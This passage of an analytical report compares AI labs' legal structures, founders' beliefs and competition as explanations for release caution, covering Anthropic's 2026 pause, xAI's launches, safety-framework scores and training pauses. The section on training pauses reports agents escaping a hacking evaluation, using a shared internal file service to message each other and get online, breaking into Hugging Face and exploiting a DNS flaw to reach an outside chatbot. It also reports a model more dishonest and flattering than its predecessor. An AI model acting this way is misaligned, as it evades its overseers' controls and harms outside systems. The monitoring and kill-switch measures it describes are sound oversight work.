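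The policy did give the trust a more specific role. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But if they rely heavily on an argument like Kaplan's, that Anthropic adds little to the danger other labs already create, both the board and the trust must now approve the risk report. Sharma asks who would make sure they sought that approval before going ahead.

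### From a conditional slowdown to a pause

On 4 June, three days after Anthropic made its listing plans public, Clark and Marina Favaro published a report for the company on AI's growing role in building AI. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic shipped. Clark and Favaro wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down, but Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In July employees of several labs wrote in *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement with 1,386 signatures, that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field.

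Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

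Giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees was the only part of his plan that Anthropic adopted on its own. Limiting the pace of progress would require other companies or governments to take part. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the company was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that Anthropic still expected to compete on releases, though it does not show that the company was rushing one.

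In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also described assessments that could lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. But Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that, apart from admitting the evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down by itself. He also found that its main business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if that plan failed.

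Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had gone further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus.

| Measure announced on 30 November | What it delays | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers |
| Limits on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened monitoring |
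| Training delay | The main training run of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting period, as an experiment | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

Only the first measure directly concerns release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to the public launch, but also quoted Amodei's separate statement that the company had already pushed back some launches because its classifiers were not good enough. The training delay may postpone a later release, though Anthropic could make up some of the time. The release pause has no fixed end, so it could set Anthropic back either more or less than the training delay.

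### Why Anthropic paused

The most favourable reading is that Amodei and the other founders sincerely feared the next models, and that their votes let them act on that fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his work on AI's risks dated back to 2016, well before he had a company to promote. He argued that careful practices at a leading lab create a "race to the top" by pushing other labs to copy them, partly because researchers choose employers with good reputations. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

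The transfer of staff supports him. Fortune reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model (Nolan, 2026)* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Such staff are scarce, and Anthropic could have announced a short delay while keeping them at work on new models.

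The founders' share of the votes probably mattered less. Outside shareholders could not have elected a board to reverse the decision, but they showed no sign of wanting to. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They reached $98.85 in early trading, after falling below the $83 listing price the previous week (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). At $98.85, each founder's holding of about 240 million shares had gained roughly $1.8 billion on paper since the previous close.

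The rise in the share price does not show that investors welcomed caution. They may have thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, or expected the legislation Amodei proposed to slow its competitors. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption, which could have alarmed some investors and impressed others. Whatever the reason, the founders did not have to defend the pause while the share price was falling. The listing had also changed who owned Anthropic much more than who controlled it, as happened when OpenAI took on investors in 2019.

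Another reading is that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model on Raschka's index three days after the announcement. Anthropic also had plenty of money. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing a new model six weeks late reduced sales over those weeks by 5% (an invented figure), the loss would be about $390 million, or 0.3% of that cash.

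The delay would hurt Anthropic much more if a competitor used the time to take its customers. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before the announcement, the pseudonymous critic CA23 argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic planned to race ahead and then use its lead to pause, but would probably be less than a month ahead. If that estimate is right, a six-week delay was a real risk, and Anthropic did not pause because it had a comfortable lead.

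*阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, offered a commercial explanation for the September essay. It accepted that the dangers were real but argued that the timing suited a company whose growth was slowing before its listing. In its account, a call for restraint gave investors a flattering explanation for slower progress, and outside evaluators could reassure banks and hospitals. The argument is weaker for November, because Anthropic had sold its shares by then. The listing may still have affected the timing, since a company might prefer to announce a costly delay after raising money.

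Critics were also putting pressure on Anthropic, which mattered because the company recruits people by promising to be careful. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that improves itself, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

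The government had already shown in June that it could force Anthropic's models off the market. In November, voters elected a Democratic House majority whose leader had promised to prioritize AI regulation. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the training delay, but that does not rule out political pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

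The least flattering reading is that the pause required little sacrifice because it had little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic would continue its research during those weeks, although he thought the estimate slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

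These estimates measure how much time the world gains, not how much money Anthropic loses. A lab could lose a lot of money on a delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives, because its competitors and its own researchers keep working. The estimates also leave out the pause on general release, which protects the public from misuse of finished models and is the step closest to release caution.

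Belief probably explains why Anthropic looked for ways to slow down, and its money and position made the particular measures possible. It is hard to give belief or legal form more credit than that, because Anthropic had the same founders and was the same PBC when it dropped its promise to pause alone in February and when it paused alone within nine months. Extending the delay after a rival has overtaken it would be much better evidence that the founders' fears can outweigh competition.

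### Musk's warnings and xAI's releases

Elon Musk is a harder case for the view that founders' beliefs explain release caution. In 2014 he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%, close to Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

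xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. Subscribers and paying developers could use the new model at once, but xAI published no system card with it. Researchers at other labs objected, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". The researchers worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the document was missing.

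xAI published Grok 4's system card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI reported that the model had outscored human experts on tests of biological knowledge, and that it used filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. Until the card appeared, customers were using the model but outsiders could not read xAI's assessment of one of its most serious risks. On the same day, xAI published the final version of its risk management policy, which it had promised for May.

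xAI published a system card on the day it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. This improved its disclosure, but not obviously its caution. xAI released the model even though, in the company's own tests, it was more often dishonest than Grok 4 and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A few weeks later, people used Grok's image tool on X to make sexualised pictures of women and children. In January 2026 xAI limited the tool to paying subscribers and then blocked some edits to pictures of real people. xAI narrowed access after the harm had become public, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before a public launch.

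Pressure from outside shareholders cannot explain this record, because Musk controlled xAI and later held most of SpaceX's votes, so he could have delayed any Grok model. A better explanation is that xAI started years after OpenAI and needed to catch up. Grok 4 may also have been less dangerous than the models Anthropic restricted in 2026, so the two labs' conduct is not directly comparable.

Musk may also believe that other people's AI is the greatest danger. Someone who thinks rivals are building a dishonest or politically biased system could consider it safer to catch up quickly than to wait. In September 2026 he said Amodei was right to call for a slowdown, days after dismissing an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction as a "psy op", or psychological manipulation. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also agreed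 with Amodei within a day. It is evidently easier for a leader to agree that everyone should slow down than to slow down first.

Leaders' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe therefore predict very little about how cautiously their labs release models. Their views of what a delay would achieve are more useful. Amodei thinks a careful lab can lead others by example, which gives him a reason to accept some delays even when other labs don't. xAI's releases show no sign of a similar view, but inferring Musk's beliefs from them would be circular, because the beliefs are supposed to explain the releases.

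### When founders leave or change their minds

Legal form has little visible effect while cautious founders are in charge, because they would be cautious anyway. A rule that binds a future chief executive may therefore look redundant for years. Defenders of protective arrangements argue that they matter later, when the founders have left, disagree with one another or want something else.

Anthropic's arrangement works partly this way. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven remain, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. If each founder had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three remain would be about 11% after five years and 54% after ten. On these invented figures, the trust would matter more each year, and studies of Anthropic's first few releases would largely miss its effect.

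However, the trust would then replace the founders' beliefs with those of its trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, so the first trustees' priorities could last or gradually change. A legal form can settle whose judgement counts on whether a model is dangerous, and make that person harder to replace, but it cannot supply the judgement itself.

The obvious reply is that founders write these rules and can often rewrite them. Three changes tested how much resistance they meet.

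| Lab | Change its leaders wanted | Who could resist | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, 2024 | End its status as a benefit corporation | Mainly its own shareholders, led by Musk | Done by May 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | End the nonprofit's control of the business | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Drop the pledge to pause alone | Its board, after consulting the trust | Done in February 2026 |

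Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. Few people knew it had given up that status until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. The change made no obvious difference to releases. xAI introduced its first Grok model only four months after announcing the company, while it was still a benefit corporation, and kept launching models quickly after it gave up the status. Musk moved fast under both forms, which is slight evidence that belief or competition affects the pace of releases more than legal form does.

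OpenAI's attempt had a different result. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. After talks with the two attorneys general and public criticism, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Investors still got the cap on their returns removed. The leaders could therefore change the limit on profits, but public officials kept them from changing who appointed the directors.

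Anthropic's form is probably harder to change than xAI's and easier than OpenAI's. Delaware law generally lets a majority of votes end a company's status as a public benefit corporation, but the board must propose the change first, and the trust can elect most of the board. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough if the trust's directors refused. The scaling policy has less protection because the company can revise it without asking stockholders.

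Outsiders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma reports that shareholders can sue to enforce them only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. The founders alone own about 1.7 billion ordinary voting shares, so the threshold is at least 170 million shares, worth more than $16 billion at the price on 30 November. The trustees, the company and the founders' own entity can also enforce the terms. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust, its protection would depend mainly on whether the trustees were willing to sue them.

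## Release practice at labs with different legal forms in 2025 and 2026

A trust or a nonprofit parent affects release caution only if it changes what a lab does before launch. By 2025, labs with very different owners were offering similar models to many of the same customers. If legal form strongly affects caution, OpenAI and Anthropic should test for longer, disclose more and make firmer commitments than Google, Meta or xAI.

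The table compares five American labs and one Chinese lab. "Unclear" means that a lab's public documents are inconclusive. Labs may do more than they disclose.

| Lab | Time for testing before launch | System card on launch day | Outside testing before release | Written conditions for withholding a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Six months for GPT-4; days for some 2025 models | Usually, but none for GPT-4.1 | Yes, for its most capable models | Yes; executives decide, and a foundation committee can halt a release |
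| Anthropic | No known minimum | Yes, for its major models | Yes, by companies and government institutes | Yes, but loosened in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No known minimum | About three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; on time for Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes, but loosely worded |
| Meta | No known minimum | Full report on Muse Spark Open came after the weights | Unclear | Yes, if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
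| xAI | No known minimum | Six weeks late for Grok 4; on time for Grok 4.1 | Unclear | Yes, but heavily qualified |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Technical papers, mostly about abilities | Unclear | None published |

Labs seldom disclose how long they test, so that column is the least informative. System cards are easier to check, but they have become a weaker sign of caution. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses models to comply with this law and the European Union's AI Act. A lab that publishes a card on launch day in 2026 may be doing so because the law requires it, so the lapses of 2025 are better evidence of what each lab chose to do.

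### Lapses in 2025

In April 2025 eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the Financial Times that they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models. They said such work would normally take several months (TechBriefly, 2025). They had spent six months on GPT-4 and had found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests save time but mainly find problems that people already knew to look for.

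OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That reasoning was defensible because OpenAI had stronger models, but it let the company decide which of its launches needed a card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. As with Bard, Google held a widely available product to a lower standard because it was labelled experimental. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card on launch day in November 2025.

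xAI's delay with Grok 4 was about twice as long. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said at the time that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but customers had to wait for the results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add a more serious detail. A draft of xAI's safety framework had set specific limits on capability, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, which xAI published in August after launching the model, left those limits out.

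A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company, and Musk controlled xAI. All three had lapses in release practice within about four months, while rival labs were releasing new reasoning models every few weeks. Competition explains this more easily than legal form does. Anthropic did not have a comparable delay in publishing a model card that spring, but OpenAI's conduct shows that a mission-protecting structure was not enough to prevent such lapses.

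### Commitments in the labs' safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic risks from advanced models. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

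The median score was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so better commitments were evidently possible. The table gives the overall scores of five labs and three scores relevant to release.

| Lab | Overall | Commitment to halt if safeguards fail | Safeguards against misuse | Risk governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 40% | 49% |
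| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 10% to 30% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | 40% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 10% to 30% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead overall, as the legal-form view predicts. Much of their lead comes from governance, which includes who decides and whether the board oversees risk. Meta and xAI did as well as Anthropic and OpenAI on the commitment to halt, which is closest to release caution. All four labs' promises had weaknesses. For example, OpenAI promised to stop development at its highest level of danger but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use, and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

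OpenAI and Anthropic, two labs with protected missions, also wrote an exception into their frameworks that lets them judge their own safeguards partly by the risk that competitors already create. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates with no trust or nonprofit parent of this kind, had the third-highest overall score, 24%. It also scored higher than OpenAI on governance, with 38%. These results might count against the legal-form view, but SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework and so may have steered it towards the criteria.

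The scores measure what labs promised, so xAI got half marks for its commitment to halt even though it had released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, before it dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues did not score DeepSeek or Alibaba because neither had published a framework.

### Grades for release in the AI Safety Index

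The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the subjects they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It relied mainly on public documents and could not check the companies' claims. All but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral answered its questionnaire.

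The overall grades are a poor test of whether legal form makes a lab cautious, because they partly measure legal form. Governance is one of the six subjects, and a company gets credit there for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit. Three other subjects bear more directly on release. Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before launch, safety frameworks cover the conditions for holding a model back, and information sharing covers what a company discloses. The last column averages the grades in these three subjects, counting a B as 3, a C as 2 and a D as 1, and adding 0.3 for a plus or subtracting 0.3 for a minus.

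| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Average of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | 2.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- | 2.3 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.4 |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D | 0.9 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D | 0.6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D | 0.6 |
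| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | 0.2 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | 0.2 |

The largest gap in grades, 0.9, is between Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which has a trust or nonprofit above it. If legal form made the main difference, the largest gap should be between OpenAI, the lowest-graded lab with a protected mission, and Google DeepMind. That gap is only 0.1, too small to mean much when seven people assigned the grades.

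The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The four have different legal forms and owners but compete for the same customers and staff, so this finding favours the competition view.

The index has a possible conflict of interest, since Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the institute. The outside panel provides some protection against bias. SaferAI, using a different method, also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. However, both the institute and SaferAI reward published documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of them.

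### How much the ranking proves

An earlier edition of the index, from July 2025, covered seven companies. Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second, according to Stocktwits. They were the only two with a structure meant to protect a mission.

If legal form had nothing to do with the ranking and every order were equally likely, the two mission-protecting labs would take the top two places about 5% of the time, because seven labs can form 21 different pairs. With the nine companies in the 2026 edition, the chance is one in 36. Multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong because the two editions are not separate experiments. They cover mostly the same labs, indicators and reviewers.

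A probability of one in 21 suggests that the result was not luck. But it could be explained by commercial position or beliefs as well as by legal form, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the other five labs in all three. Both depend on selling access to their own models, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. A company that sells only AI, and sells it to businesses, has a commercial reason to document its safety tests. Both labs' founders also set out to build very powerful AI while warning that it could be catastrophic.

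Differences between countries make the lower half of the ranking harder to interpret. Chinese labs must answer to the government before launching a public service, and they have less reason to publish a framework in English for outside readers. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. Mistral, which ranks last, is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, so the difference is not only between China and the West. But Mistral is also small, far behind the leading labs, and run by people who play down catastrophic risk.

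A better test would need a lab that didn't fit the pattern, such as a trust-controlled company far behind its rivals, or one whose leaders dismissed catastrophic risk. The index includes no company of either kind.

### Training pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could all write files to an internal service that supplied software components. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and then to get online.

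That month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic's models, by contrast, had not technically escaped, because somebody had given them internet access by mistake. Both companies responded by stopping some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

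| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped first | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, in-house tests |
| Training pause | Two weeks, for the latest models meant for release | Several weeks, for higher-risk training environments |
| Still on hold when announced | Its largest planned run | Some high-risk environments |
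| Staff and computing power | Monitoring took about 20% extra computing power on the work it covered | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups | METR |

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed. Reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old work.

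OpenAI stopped again a month later, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The company has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

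These pauses are only indirect evidence of release caution because they stopped training rather than launches, though they may have delayed later models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also influenced its response. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI had published the rule more than a year earlier, so the rule was not created for Astra.

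The two labs behaved so similarly that comparing them reveals little about the effect of legal form. Both are PBCs with a body meant to protect the mission, but OpenAI did not credit its foundation's committee with the August pause when announcing it, and press accounts of Anthropic's pause do not credit its trust. Both companies also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that they were preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to be more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits rather than ad hoc decisions.

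Meta would make a more useful comparison, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists it as a third company whose models reached real organisations during tests. If Meta kept training while the two public benefit corporations stopped, that would support the view that legal form affects caution. But labs choose when to disclose a pause, so silence from Meta would not show whether it had paused.

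### OpenAI's release review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by the public. OpenAI now requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI runs the model in isolation during research. Before employees can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier programming jobs. The company also adds the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees then use the model on real tasks while the company monitors all of the model's actions.

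Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the safeguards with an automated system, and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. It publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. A group of senior staff may check the decision at any stage, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The period of staff use is a sensible addition because earlier tests had missed problems. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its usual pre-release tests did not catch. The company suspended employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use instead of afterward, and the new review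 does this.

The institute also wanted OpenAI to stop executives from overriding the internal safety group, but the Preparedness Framework still lets them reject the group's advice. OpenAI has not published a minimum testing time either, and without one the review would not prevent a repeat of April 2025.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for judging catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

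Outsiders may be able to check more of the process in future. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Sam Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. NPR found the actual terms narrower in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees,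 and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

### Google's written rules

Google has no nonprofit parent or trust, but its safety framework covers some of the same dangers as OpenAI's review. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with extending the framework to cover manipulation, the use of models by its own staff, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

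Stelling and colleagues assessed whether twelve frameworks covered four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. Only Google's covered all four. Google is a subsidiary of a listed company, and its framework covered at least as wide a range of risks as those of the two public benefit corporations.

Google promised less about what it would do if it found one of these dangers. It called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and did not tie them to any level of acceptable risk. It also listed safeguards against misuse that it "may include" once a model crossed a threshold, but did not commit to them.

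The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google, if any, could halt a launch without the agreement of Google's executives. OpenAI's written rules give that power to its foundation's committee. This remains the clearest difference between the two labs' release procedures.
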